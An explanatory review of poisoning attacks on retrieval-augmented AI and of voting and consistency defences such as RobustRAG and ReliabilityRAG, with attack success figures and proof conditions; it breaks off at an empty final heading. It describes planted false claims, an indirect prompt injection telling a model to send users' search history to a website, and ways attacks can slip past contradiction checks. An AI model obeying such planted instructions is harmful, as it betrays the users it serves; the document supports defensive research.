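# Do honest-majority defences for retrieval-augmented AI hold when several documents are poisoned?

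## How retrieved documents are poisoned, and what an honest majority means

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a large language model receives a few documents along with each question and uses them to answer it. The documents come from an outside collection, such as Wikipedia, a company's internal files or the open web. Developers use RAG because a model's own knowledge stops at its training date and because models sometimes invent facts. Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity are familiar examples.

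The method also gives anyone who can write to the collection some influence over the answer. An attacker who plants false documents there can steer the system to a false answer on chosen questions. One family of defences goes with the answer that most of the fetched documents support, which should be right if most of those documents are honest. Whether it is right depends on how many planted documents the system fetches and how many of the honest ones are useful.

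### From question to answer

*Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences by Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), divides a standard RAG system into two stages, retrieval and generation. In the first stage, a program called the retriever turns the question and every document in the collection into vectors, long lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It scores each document by how close its vector is to the question's, and passes the k highest-scoring documents to the language model. In most of the studies here, k is 5 or 10. The language model then reads the question, the k documents and an instruction to answer from them, and writes a reply. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, explain their voting defence, RobustRAG, using the question "What is the name of the highest mountain?" Given honest pages about the Himalayas,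 the model answers "Mount Everest".

Neither stage tests whether a document is true. The retriever measures how close a document is to the question, and a page that names Mount Fuji as the highest mountain can be just as close as one that names Everest. Bad answers can also occur without an attacker. Xiang and colleagues recall that Google's AI Overviews once suggested putting glue on pizza because of unreliable content on indexed web pages.

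### Planting a false answer

Much of the later work starts from an attack that Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) describe in *PoisonedRAG*. The attacker picks a target question and a target answer (Fuji, in the running example) and adds a few texts to the collection. They suggest that the attacker could do this by editing Wikipedia pages, publishing fake news or hosting websites that the collection's builders will gather, or, for a private database, by being an insider. The attacker cannot read the collection or query the language model. In the "black-box" version the attacker has no access to the retriever either. In the "white-box" version the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when a system uses a publicly released retriever.

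A planted text has to rank among the top k for the target question and lead the model to the target answer. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of questions that people typed into Google, Zou and colleagues tested texts that the retriever fetched every time but that made no false claim, and the model gave the target answer to 3% of questions. Plain disinformation, written without regard to retrieval, made up about half of the retrieved texts and produced the target answer for 69% of questions. Texts that met both conditions produced it for 97%.

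The usual setting is five planted texts per question. The Natural Questions collection holds 2,681,468 texts, so five are about 0.0002% of it. That share matters little, because the model receives only the k documents that the retriever fetches. If those include all five planted texts, they fill a five-document context and half of a ten-document one.

Zou and colleagues also ran the attack on a Wikipedia collection of 21,015,324 passages, where five texts are one in 4.2 million. Although this collection was eight times larger than the previous one, success on the Natural Questions targets fell only from 97% to 95%. In the black-box version, the planted texts were retrieved for 0.3% of 1,000 other questions and changed none of the answers, so an operator who spot-checked the system on random questions would probably notice nothing.

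A voting defence depends on the poisoned share of the retrieved documents, k′/k, where k is the number of documents retrieved and k′ is the number of those that the attacker controls. Li, Guo and Xu (2026) base their argument in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* on the difference between this share and the poisoned share of the whole collection. They argue that an attacker can poison a negligible fraction of the collection and still control most of what the model reads. How often this happens in practice is an empirical question that depends on the retriever and on how the planted texts enter the collection.

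An undefended RAG system can give the attacker's answer even when most of the retrieved documents are honest. Zou and colleagues retrieved five documents per question and varied how many of them were planted. On Natural Questions, in the black-box version of the attack, one planted text among four honest ones produced the target answer for 48% of questions, two for 76%, three for 84%, four for 90% and five for all of them. With 50 retrieved documents and five planted ones, a poisoned share of about 10%, the attack still succeeded for 41% of questions on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions need facts from more than one article. A defence that counts documents has the most to offer in these low-share cases, because most of the documents are honest but the model often fails to follow them.

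*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) tabulates 21 published evaluations of poisoning defences by the poison they used. Several of them reuse the texts or method from *PoisonedRAG*. *DenialRAG* (2026) instead studies attacks that plant a single document. If several useful honest documents are also retrieved, a majority vote ought to survive such an attack.

### False claims and planted instructions

A planted document can contain a false claim, such as that Mount Fuji is the highest mountain on Earth, or an instruction to the model, such as to ignore its task and send the user's search history to a website. Researchers call planting such instructions indirect prompt injection. Tran and colleagues distinguish misleading evidence from text that the model may take as a command. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), which proposes a layered defence, distinguishes corrupting a particular fact from hijacking the model's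 behaviour.

Planted instructions are easier to detect than false claims. An instruction to a language model looks odd in an encyclopaedia article, and Zou and colleagues cite earlier work that detected such instructions with few false alarms. A false claim, however, has the same form as a true one. Zou and colleagues tried to detect their own planted texts by perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text and so gives a rough gauge of its quality. They could not catch most of the planted texts without also flagging a large fraction of the clean ones. When nothing in a document marks it as false, a defence has to compare it with the other documents. Both the voting defences and their critics work with that comparison, and they deal mainly with false claims. Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG against both false claims and instructions, because a model that reads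 documents separately confines either kind of damage to the answer it gives from the planted document.

### What the studies count

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attacked questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. Studies differ over which questions go into the denominator. Zou and colleagues count every target question, as do Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) in *GuardRAG*, whether or not the planted documents reached the model. Li and colleagues count only "exposed" questions, where at least one planted document reached the top k. In their main experiment, with three planted texts per question and k at five, the undefended system gave the attacker's answer for 57.6% of exposed questions and 54.7% of all attacked questions. The gap is small because nearly every question was exposed. It would widen with a retriever that kept out more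 planted documents, and a reader who compared rates across papers without checking the denominator could then mistake good retrieval for a good defence, or overlook the good retrieval.

Most of these studies count an attack as successful if the target answer appears as a string anywhere in the reply. This test takes little computation and is roughly accurate. When Zou and colleagues checked GPT-4's replies on Natural Questions by hand, they found a 92% success rate, compared with 97% by string matching. One reply that only string matching counted as a success credited John Williams with the music of *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe" and then correctly named Andrew Lloyd Webber.

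The more serious limit is that a defence can keep the attacker's answer ("Fuji") out of a reply without restoring the correct one ("Everest"). Li and colleagues took questions on which the undefended system had given the attacker's answer and reran them with their most aggressive filter. The system still gave the attacker's answer to 12% of them, but it gave the correct answer to only 21% and some other answer to 61%. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) takes up a similar problem and examines what attack success rates leave out. Where a study reports accuracy under attack, that figure is the better guide to whether a defence has restored the correct answer.

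Clean accuracy is the share of questions that a system answers correctly when nothing is poisoned. It is needed alongside the attack success rate because a system that always replied "I don't know" would have an attack success rate of zero. Clean accuracy is hard to compare between papers. The undefended system of Zou and colleagues answered 70% of their 100 Natural Questions targets correctly, while the undefended system of Li and colleagues, with a much smaller model and 1,000 sampled questions, answered 32.8% correctly. Within a single study, however, one can compare the defended and undefended systems to see how much clean accuracy the defence loses.

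### The honest-majority assumption

Xiang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence, the language model, the collection and even the user's question, and who can put any text at any rank. The only restriction is that at most k′ of the k retrieved documents are malicious. They sort the retrieved documents into three groups. Useful honest documents contain information that bears on the question, noisy honest documents contain nothing useful or malicious, and malicious documents contain whatever the attacker chooses. They claim that the task is "tractable and meaningful only when useful benign passages outnumber malicious ones", since otherwise even a person could not find the right answer from the documents alone.

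The words "from the documents alone" matter because a person who already knows that Everest is the highest mountain would not be fooled by any number of pages saying it is Fuji. Xiang and colleagues exclude such prior knowledge, arguing that nobody would need retrieval if the model's memory were reliable. They also exclude search rank and publication date, because an attacker can manipulate both.

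If u is the number of useful honest documents among the k retrieved, the assumption is u > k′. This is stricter than requiring that fewer than half of the documents be poisoned. Only k − k′ documents are honest, so u > k′ guarantees that k′ is below k/2. But k′ can be below k/2 without u exceeding k′, if enough of the honest documents are irrelevant. For example, the retriever may well fetch an honest page about mountaineering boots, but that page adds no vote for Everest. The table shows some invented cases for the mountain question with k = 10.

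| Planted for Fuji (k′) | Useful honest (u) | Irrelevant honest | Poisoned share | Fewer than half poisoned? | Honest majority (u > k′)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 10% | yes | yes |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 30% | yes | yes |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 30% | yes | no |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 40% | yes | no (tie) |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 50% | no | no |

Two of these cases have the same poisoned share, 30%, but fall on opposite sides of the line, so the share alone isn't enough to tell whether a consensus defence is safe on a given question. Each planted document adds one to k′ and pushes one honest document off the bottom of the list. If that document was useful, u falls by one.

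The honest-majority assumption is easy to meet for the mountain question because the web has many pages about Everest. For an obscure question, the collection may hold only one or two useful documents, and then two planted texts are enough to break the assumption at any k. An attacker who can choose the question can pick an obscure one. The defender cannot simply count u, because that requires telling useful honest documents from planted ones, which is the problem the defence is meant to solve.

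Even when the honest-majority assumption holds, it does not guarantee a correct answer. One useful page may lead the model to "Mount Everest" and another to "Sagarmatha", the mountain's Nepali name, and a simple count would treat these as different answers. Li and colleagues similarly note that the guarantees of voting defences depend on how many useful honest answers there are and how consistent they are with one another. If three of five documents are honest but each give a different answer, the two planted documents can form the largest agreeing group.

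It is debatable how often real systems meet the condition. Xiang and colleagues think that k′ is typically small in web search, because the search engine is trustworthy and an attacker is unlikely to control all of the top-ranked sites. Most of their experiments use one malicious document out of ten. When they raised the number to five, the robustness they could prove necessarily fell to zero. The standard *PoisonedRAG* setting uses five planted texts and k = 5, so every retrieved document could be poisoned. *TriShieldRAG* explicitly assumes that poisoned documents are a minority. According to the paper, the rules it builds on all degrade once corrupted inputs become the majority.

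Consensus defences treat agreement among the retrieved documents as evidence of truth, since most honest sources will name Everest as the highest mountain. Li et al. and Jiao et al. treat unusually close agreement as a possible sign of coordination, because texts written to get the answer "Fuji" to one particular question will also resemble each other.

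## The case for voting: one document, one vote

An undefended system puts all the retrieved documents into one prompt, and nothing limits how much a single planted document can change the reply. A voting system instead answers the question separately from each document and returns the most common answer, so a planted document gets one vote, however long or persuasive it is.

Xiang and colleagues built this idea into RobustRAG in 2024 and presented it as the first defence against poisoned retrieval to come with a proof. The defender does not need to identify false documents, and the proof holds against any attacker who controls at most k′ of the k retrieved documents.

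### From documents to isolated answers

RobustRAG splits the k retrieved documents into separate groups, by default with one document in each. It sends the language model a separate prompt for each group, containing the question, the group's text and an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the text has nothing relevant, and gets back an isolated answer. For the mountain question with k = 10, seven pages might lead to some form of "Mount Everest", two pages about climbing equipment to "I don't know", and a planted page to "Mount Fuji". The system discards the two "I don't know" replies and combines the other eight answers.

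A planted page can change its own isolated answer to anything and push an honest page off the bottom of the list. But it can't affect the prompts that contain the other documents, or the answers to those prompts. Because the proofs rely on this separation, they cover any planted text.

On a single graphics processor with Mistral-7B, a small open model, RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long per question as the undefended system. The slowdown is less than tenfold, even though RobustRAG uses ten prompts instead of one, because each prompt is short.

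### How large the vote margin has to be

Plain majority voting suits multiple-choice questions because two documents that support the same option produce the same answer letter. It also gives the simplest proof.

Suppose the attacker adds k′ documents and all of them reach the top k. They displace the k′ lowest-ranked honest documents. The k − k′ highest-ranked honest documents remain, whatever the planted ones contain and wherever they rank. If the model always picks its most probable next word, as it did in these experiments, the same prompt always produces the same answer. The isolated answers from the remaining honest documents are therefore fixed, and an evaluator can count them before an attack.

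Let A be the number of those answers that support the leading option and B the number that support the runner-up. The planted documents cannot take votes away from the leader. The most they can do is to vote together for the runner-up, which then has B + k′ votes. The leader still wins if A > B + k′, or

A − B > k′.

The leading answer is safe if its vote margin among the remaining honest documents exceeds the number of planted ones. The table applies this to an invented example of the mountain question with k = 10, in which the model wrongly answers K2 from one honest page and abstains on another.

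| Planted (k′) | Honest documents left | Everest | K2 | Abstain | Vote margin | Worst case, Everest to K2 | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 to 3 | yes |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 to 4 | yes |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 to 5 | no |

The guarantee no longer holds with four planted documents, even though six of the ten are honest. It fails this soon because each extra planted document raises the required margin by one and, in this example, also replaces an honest vote for Everest.

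An attack can still fail once the guarantee is lost. Four planted pages for Fuji would only tie with the four honest pages for Everest. They would win if they named K2 instead, because K2 already has an honest vote. The certificate has to cover that case because the attacker may be satisfied with any false answer.

The certificate is stricter than the honest-majority assumption, u > k′. If all the useful honest documents give the same answer, the certificate requires u > k′ + w, where w is the largest number of honest documents that agree on one wrong answer. Suppose there are three planted documents, and the honest documents give four right answers, two votes for K2 and one abstention. Useful honest documents outnumber planted ones by four to three, but among honest documents the right answer leads K2 by only two votes, and the certificate requires a lead of at least four. Honest mistakes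 matter most when they agree on the same wrong answer. If the two wrong votes were for different mountains, the lead would be three, still one short. Replacing one of those votes with a fifth right answer would raise the lead to four, which is enough.

Abstentions, on the other hand, do little harm when k′ is small. With one planted document, a plain vote returns the right answer even if only two of the nine honest documents give it and the other seven abstain, as can happen with an obscure question.

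An attacker who edits existing pages is harder to resist than one who adds new ones, because they can target the pages that matter most. Each edited page can take a vote from the leader and give one to the runner-up, so with k′ edited pages, the leader's margin across all k original documents must exceed 2k′. In Xiang and colleagues' multiple-choice test, with one malicious document out of ten, a right answer was guaranteed for 71% of questions when the attacker added a page and 59% when the attacker edited one.

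### What the certificate measures

A wide vote margin shows only that the attacker cannot change the winning answer, which can still be wrong if most of the honest pages are out of date. Xiang and colleagues therefore work out every reply that an attacker with k′ documents could cause, score each one against a reference answer, and take the lowest score. For a question with a right or wrong answer, this score is one if all of these replies are correct and zero otherwise. Certified accuracy is the share of questions that score one.

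An operator cannot run this check on a live question because it requires the correct answer and retrieved documents that are known to be clean. It can also take a lot of computation. Operators can therefore use the certificate only to evaluate the defence on a benchmark before deployment. A certified accuracy of 38% gives them a lower bound on accuracy for similar questions, but a user cannot know whether a particular question is among the 38%.

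### Counting keywords in free-text answers

Free-text answers are harder to count, because a plain vote would treat "Mount Everest" and "The highest mountain is named Everest" as different answers. RobustRAG can count keywords instead. It extracts informative words, such as nouns, names, numbers and adjectives, from each isolated answer, along with phrases made of neighbouring informative words. Each keyword counts once per answer, so a planted page that makes the model write "Fuji" fifty times adds only one to the count. The system keeps every keyword whose count reaches a threshold, sorts them alphabetically, and asks the model to answer the question from that list without any documents.

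The threshold is the smaller of α·n and β, where n is the number of isolated answers that do not abstain, α is a fraction, and β is a whole number. The threshold depends on n because a fixed one might remove every keyword when few documents contain anything relevant.

The certificate follows the same reasoning as the plain vote. In an example with k = 10, k′ = 1, α = 0.2 and β = 3, the nine honest pages yield seven answers with "Everest", one with "Sagarmatha" and one abstention. If the planted page also produces an answer, n is 9 and the threshold is 1.8. If it abstains, n is 8 and the threshold is 1.6. In both cases, a keyword must appear in at least two answers to get on the list. "Everest" always does, and "Fuji" never does because its count is at most one. "Sagarmatha" has a count of one from the honest pages, so the attacker can add it to the list or leave it off. Leaving aside any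 other words, the model can therefore receive only two different lists. The evaluator runs the model on both and certifies the question if both replies contain the reference answer.

A false keyword can get onto the list with the support of a fifth of the answers, so this is not a strict majority rule. The example's values, 0.2 and 3, are the defaults that Xiang and colleagues used for short answers. With ten documents, 0.2n can never exceed 2, so the cap of 3 has no effect. A keyword needs the support of two isolated answers when six to ten of them do not abstain, and of only one when five or fewer do not abstain.

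Suppose eight honest pages all lead to Everest and two planted pages lead to Fuji. In a plain vote, Everest would win easily, by eight votes to two. Under keyword counting, however, n is 10, the threshold is 2, and "Fuji" gets onto the list beside "Everest". The list does not include the counts, so the model cannot tell that eight answers supported Everest and only two supported Fuji. It will probably still choose Everest, because that fact appeared many times in its training data. On an obscure question, it would have much less training knowledge to rely on.

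A sound certificate has to return zero in this case. Two planted pages can add any word, so there are far too many possible lists to check, and Xiang and colleagues treat certification as failed when the attacker controls more than about 15 keywords. Read literally, their published pseudocode looks for attacker-controlled keywords only among the words in the honest answers, so it would miss "Fuji" and might certify the question by mistake. The theorem holds here only if the procedure also checks words that no honest answer contains. The same problem arises with a single planted document when four or fewer honest documents give an answer, because the threshold is then at most 1.

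Higher thresholds keep more malicious keywords off the list, which raises certified accuracy, but they also exclude more honest ones, which lowers clean accuracy. The default for biographies was α = 0.4 and β = 4, so with ten answers a keyword must appear in at least four.

### Adding up probabilities

Keyword counting loses a lot of detail when the answer is a paragraph. RobustRAG's other method, decoding aggregation, combines the documents while the model writes. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. RobustRAG first leaves out any document for which the model is at least 99% likely to reply "I don't know". It then computes the next-token probabilities separately for each remaining document, always with the same partial reply, and adds them up.

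The system writes the token with the highest total if it leads the second-highest by more than a set amount, η. Otherwise it writes the token the model would choose without any documents. An attacker who controls only the documents cannot affect that token. The model can also predict many tokens in a long text, such as the "in" of "was born in", from the preceding words alone.

A probability is at most 1, so k′ planted documents can add at most k′ to any token's total. Let A and B now be the highest and second-highest totals over the honest documents. In the worst case, the planted documents reduce the gap between them by k′, so the leading token is certain to win if A − B > η + k′. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set η to zero, which gives the same condition as the plain vote, with sums of probabilities in place of whole votes.

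This makes the model's confidence important. Suppose that five honest pages each give Everest a probability of 0.55 and K2 a probability of 0.40, and that the remaining pages abstain. Everest would win a plain vote five to nil, but its lead in summed probabilities is only 0.75, and one planted page that gives K2 a probability close to 1 could reverse it. The condition also has to hold at every step of the reply, so one uncertain word can leave a question without a certificate.

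With a larger η, some of these uncertain steps no longer end the proof. For example, when η = 4 and k′ = 1, the system always writes the leading token if the gap is above 5. If the gap is between 3 and 5, the attacker can decide whether the system writes the leading token or the no-document token, but cannot introduce a third. At 3 or below, the system always writes the no-document token. The evaluator follows both branches wherever the attacker has a choice, collects all the replies that can result, and takes the lowest score among them. In a small part of the experiments, more than a thousand replies were possible, so Xiang and colleagues scored a random sample of 100. Those figures are therefore approximations, not proofs.

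The tests of this method used short biographies, which a language model scored from 0 to 100. With Mistral-7B and no attack, the undefended system scored 78.4. RobustRAG scored 71.2 with η = 1 and 63.4 with η = 4, and its certified scores were about 45.6 and 51.2, respectively. Mistral-7B scored 59.4 without any documents, so the higher η improved the guarantee but lost most of the benefit of retrieval.

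Decoding aggregation also needs the model's token probabilities, whereas keyword counting works with any model that returns text. Xiang and colleagues did not run decoding aggregation on GPT-3.5 because OpenAI's interface would have required a separate call for every token.

### Larger groups, fewer votes

With one document per group, the model forms each isolated answer from a single document. It may therefore abstain even when two partly informative documents would together answer the question. This is a bigger problem for questions that need facts from several documents. Xiang and colleagues leave those to future work, but suggest that a system could break them into simpler questions.

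Putting more documents in each group helps with this, because each isolated answer is then based on more material. But it also leaves fewer answers to count, and a single planted document can spoil a whole group. If each group contains ω documents, the number of groups is k/ω, rounded up. The attacker does the most damage by getting each planted document into a different group. The vote can be safe only if clean groups outnumber spoiled ones, as the table shows for k = 10.

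| Documents per group (ω) | Groups that vote | Most planted documents a plain vote can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 (no defence) | 1 | 0 |

The last column assumes that every clean group gives the right answer. With groups of three and one planted document, three clean groups remain, and if one of them votes for the runner-up, the margin falls to one and the guarantee is lost. Grouping also complicates the proof, because a planted document shifts the honest ones below it down the list and changes which ones are grouped together. The evaluator therefore has to check every position the planted documents could take, which means 45 arrangements for two planted documents among ten.

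In the experiments, larger groups generally raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy. Decoding aggregation with Mistral-7B initially lowered clean accuracy by seven percentage points on RealtimeQA, a benchmark of questions about recent news. Groups of three removed that loss and kept certified accuracy above zero. An operator who expects at most one planted document might accept the lower certified accuracy, but one who expects two cannot, because two documents could spoil two of the four groups and leave no majority.

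Retrieving more documents is another way to get more votes. When Xiang and colleagues raised k from 2 to 20 and kept k′ at 1, both clean and certified accuracy improved, but the gains were smaller beyond k = 10 because lower-ranked pages rarely added new information.

### RobustRAG against one planted document

The main experiments used 100 questions from each question-answering benchmark and ten pages from Google Search per question, one of them malicious. The table gives the results for keyword counting and the same models' accuracy without retrieval.

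| Model | Benchmark | No retrieval | RobustRAG, clean | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | RealtimeQA | 8% | 71% | 38% |
| Mistral-7B | Natural Questions | 30% | 61% | 26% |
| Llama2-7B | RealtimeQA | 2% | 64% | 34% |
| Llama2-7B | Natural Questions | 10% | 56% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | RealtimeQA | 2% | 56.4% | 37.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | 24.6% | 54.2% | 37% |

Any system that puts all the documents into one prompt has a certified accuracy of zero, because the proof must allow for one poisoned document controlling the whole reply. A certified accuracy of 38% was therefore a real advance. On RealtimeQA, where the models answer almost no questions correctly without documents, RobustRAG kept most of the benefit of retrieval and could guarantee about half of it.

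The case is weaker on Natural Questions. Mistral-7B answers 30% of those questions correctly without retrieval, and planted documents cannot affect that figure. RobustRAG's certified accuracy was 26% with keyword aggregation and 29% with decoding aggregation. An operator who cared only about the worst case would have done slightly better to switch retrieval off, though that would have roughly halved clean accuracy. With 100 questions, these differences in worst-case accuracy are well within sampling error.

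Xiang and colleagues describe the loss of clean accuracy as minimal in most cases, which is true for the two smaller models. But keyword counting lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on RealtimeQA by nine points, from 65.4% without the defence.

Part of the gap between clean and certified accuracy comes from free-text answers, because pages can give the same answer in different words. On the multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, plain voting with Mistral-7B reached 81% clean and 71% certified accuracy. Fixed options remove the differences in wording, so matching answers are counted together. This helps the honest pages more than a single planted page, whose answer no other page shares.

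RobustRAG did much better against actual attacks than its certificates suggest. On RealtimeQA with Mistral-7B, when a false claim was planted, the undefended system gave the attacker's answer to 80% of questions and the correct answer to 16%. With keyword counting, these figures were 15% and 72%. A planted instruction succeeded on 66% of questions without the defence and 15% with it. Across all models and benchmarks, the attack success rate against RobustRAG never exceeded 15%, and for biographies it was zero. The planted page repeated its content several times to strengthen the attack, but repetition does not help much when each page has one vote.

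For that Mistral-7B test, accuracy under the worst possible attack should lie between 38% and 72%. The lower limit comes from the certificate, and the upper limit comes from the two attacks that Xiang and colleagues tried. They took both attacks from earlier work on undefended systems, so a page written to defeat keyword counting might do more damage. Such a page could exploit the threshold, because a single planted answer gets its keyword onto the list whenever most of the honest pages abstain.

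In all of these results, 10% of the documents are poisoned. This fits the view of Xiang and colleagues that one attacker can rarely capture many of the top results in web search. They accept that if an attacker can corrupt many documents, a further defence is needed at the retrieval stage to remove some of the planted documents before the vote.

Others have since looked for better ways to combine the answers. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, report attack success rates as low as 1% with an accuracy of 71% for another provably robust method, though the 1% is their best result and not a typical one. *ReliabilityRAG*, by Shen, favours documents that show stronger signs of reliability, such as a high search rank. Instead of counting votes, it looks for the largest set of documents that do not contradict one another.

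## The case for keeping the largest consistent group

RobustRAG protects the final reply by showing the model only one retrieved document at a time, but this loses most of what the honest documents contain. A consensus defence can avoid this loss by using the answers from individual documents only to choose which documents to trust, then giving the model those documents in full.

Shen takes this approach in ReliabilityRAG, a defence for systems that answer from web search results.

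### From isolated answers to a consistent set

As in RobustRAG, the system first collects an isolated answer from each document and drops any document that leads to "I don't know".

Next, a natural language inference model compares every pair of remaining answers. This is a small classifier that labels one statement as supporting another, contradicting it or doing neither. The system then builds a graph in which each document is a point, and it joins two points with a line if the model's estimated probability that their answers contradict each other is above 0.5.

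The system then looks for the largest set of documents with no line between any two of them, called a maximum independent set. For k up to about 20, it can check every subset, at most about a million, in milliseconds. If two sets tie for largest, the system takes the one with the highest-ranked document. If they share that document, it compares their next-highest, and so on. It then puts the chosen documents into one prompt, and the model answers from them as an undefended system would.

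Suppose three honest pages produce the answers "Mount Everest", "Everest, at 8,849 metres" and "a peak on the border between Nepal and China", while two planted pages produce "Mount Fuji". The third honest answer doesn't name Everest, so a keyword count would not count it towards Everest. But it is consistent with the other two honest answers and contradicts "Mount Fuji", so a good contradiction test would put the three honest pages in one group and the two planted pages in a smaller one.

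### What full documents preserve

Shen compared the two defences using ten Google Search results per question, one of which carried a planted instruction. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, as percentages of correct answers, except for biographies, which are scored out of 100. A larger model, GPT-4o, did the marking.

| Benchmark | System | No attack | Planted at rank 1 | Planted at rank 10 |
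|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | Undefended | 77 | 49 | 64 |
| RealtimeQA | RobustRAG (keywords) | 71 | 68 | 70 |
| RealtimeQA | ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |
| Natural Questions | Undefended | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41 |
| Natural Questions | RobustRAG (keywords) | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Natural Questions | ReliabilityRAG | 66 | 59.6 | 65.4 |
| Biographies | Undefended | 81 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| Biographies | RobustRAG (keywords) | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
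| Biographies | ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79 |

ReliabilityRAG's gain over RobustRAG is clearest on the biographies. Without an attack, RobustRAG scored about 20 points less than the undefended system, while ReliabilityRAG lost less than one point. On the two question-answering benchmarks, ReliabilityRAG also avoided nearly all of the six-point loss that keyword counting caused.

ReliabilityRAG's advantage on short answers is much smaller when the planted page ranks first. On RealtimeQA, it was two questions out of 100. The advantage was also smaller at rank 1 when the planted page made a false claim. ReliabilityRAG answered 70% of RealtimeQA questions correctly with the false page at rank 1 and 76% with it at rank 10, while RobustRAG answered 67% and 68%.

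With Mistral-7B and ten documents, the extra work raised the median time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds, mostly because of the isolated answers.

Putting the chosen documents into one prompt also creates a security risk, because a planted document among them can influence the whole reply instead of counting as a single vote. The protection therefore depends almost entirely on keeping planted documents out of the chosen set.

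### Sampling from fifty documents

Each extra document doubles the number of subsets, so with k = 50 the system cannot check them all. Shen's second version draws two documents at random, asks the model to answer from that pair, and repeats this 20 times. It then applies the contradiction test and the search for the largest consistent set to the 20 pairs instead of the 50 documents.

The draws favour documents that seem more reliable. An operator could set the weights from a source's reputation or citation count. In the experiments, each document had 0.9 times the weight of the one ranked above it, so the top document accounted for about 10% of the draws, the 25th for 0.8%, and the last for less than 0.1%.

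With GPT-4o-mini on RealtimeQA, this version answered 77% of questions correctly without an attack. It scored 69% with a planted instruction at rank 1, 79% at rank 25 and 77% at rank 50. RobustRAG, using the same 50 documents, scored 66% without an attack and between 61% and 63% with one.

The weights help only if the planted document ranks low. With Mistral-7B on the same benchmark, the planted document got into the final selection for 61% of questions when it ranked first, 12% when it ranked 25th and under 1% when it ranked last. The attack success rate against ReliabilityRAG fell from about 22% at rank 1 to 1% at rank 50. The rate against RobustRAG hardly changed with rank, and was lower than ReliabilityRAG's at rank 1.

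### What the guarantees require

Shen proves two theorems about the version that compares single documents. In the first, if the contradiction test makes no errors, the system recovers exactly the honest documents whenever k′ < k/2. The k − k′ honest documents do not contradict one another, so they form a consistent set. A planted document contradicts every honest one, so any consistent set that includes it contains only planted documents and has at most k′ members. When k′ < k/2, the honest set is larger.

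The proof requires an accurate classifier, and all the honest documents must be relevant and give compatible answers. If one honest page wrongly names K2, an accurate classifier will label it as contradicting the pages that name Everest, and the proof no longer applies.

The k in the theorem therefore counts only relevant documents, which can be far fewer than the system retrieves. On average, only 26% of the documents for a RealtimeQA question and 31% for a Natural Questions question contained the correct answer word for word. Some of the others may have given the answer in different words, but ten search results could easily include only two or three useful ones. To study larger attacks without this complication, Shen replaced the pages that lacked the answer with rephrased versions of pages that had it.

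The second theorem allows the test to make mistakes. Let m = k − k′ be the number of honest documents. Let ε₁ be the chance that the test reports a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ the chance that it misses one between an honest and a planted answer. The theorem requires

- k′ ≤ k/5,
- ε₁ < μ/m,
- ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em),

where e is about 2.718, μ is a constant between 0 and 1/2, and δ is a constant between 0 and 1. If k is also large enough, the chance that the selected set contains any planted document falls exponentially as k grows.

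With k = 10, k′ = 2 and μ = 1/4, the false-alarm rate ε₁ must be below about 3%, while the miss rate ε₂ can be as high as about 23%. Misses matter less because a planted document can join a large honest group only if the test misses its contradiction with every member, whereas a single false alarm can split the honest group. The limit on false alarms tightens as the number of documents grows, falling to about 0.3% with k = 100 and k′ = 20.

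The theorem gives only a weak guarantee at the values of k that most systems use. One step of the proof shows that the chance of false alarms breaking up the honest group is at most e^(−μ(m−1)/6). In the example with k = 10, that bound is about 75%, and it falls to about 4% only at k = 100.

For small k, Shen instead simulates 5,000 random contradiction graphs per setting, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20% or 40%. The planted documents never contradicted one another, which is the worst case for the defender. Even so, the chance of selecting a planted document stayed close to zero until about three of ten documents, or seven of twenty, were planted.

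Both the theorem and the simulation treat errors on different pairs as independent, which is doubtful. If seven honest pages all lead to "Mount Everest", comparing a planted answer with each of them is almost the same comparison seven times, so the test will probably get all seven right or all seven wrong.

Shen tried an attack in which the planted page gives the right and the wrong answer as alternatives, which the contradiction test rarely treats as contradicting the right one. With k = 50, Mistral-7B and the planted page at rank 1, the page got into the final selection for 72% of RealtimeQA questions instead of 61%. Accuracy did not fall, because the attacker had to weaken the false claim to pass the test, and the model usually chose the answer that the honest pages also gave. Shen accepts that other attacks of this kind need study.

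Another experiment suggests that the protection comes only partly from the contradiction test. Shen reversed the test's verdict on a random half of all pairs, which made it no better than chance. With Mistral-7B, ten documents and a planted instruction at rank 10, accuracy on RealtimeQA fell from 60% to 51%, still far above the undefended system's 12%. Much of the benefit in this case must come from other steps, such as dropping irrelevant pages and favouring highly ranked ones.

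The sampling version has its own guarantee, which depends on the weight of the planted documents rather than their number. If their total weight is η, a pair is clean with probability (1 − η)². For η = 0.1, this is 81%, and the probability that at least half of 20 pairs are clean is at least 97.9%. The final selection is less likely to be clean, because the contradiction test must also choose correctly among the pairs.

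For clean pairs to be in the majority on average, η must stay below about 0.29. With the default weights, and if every document is relevant, an attacker could hold the bottom 38 of the 50 ranks without reaching that limit, but would exceed it by holding the top four. Whether the honest-majority assumption holds therefore depends on which ranks the attacker can reach. Near the limit, 20 draws are far too few for a useful guarantee.

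### How a minority can win

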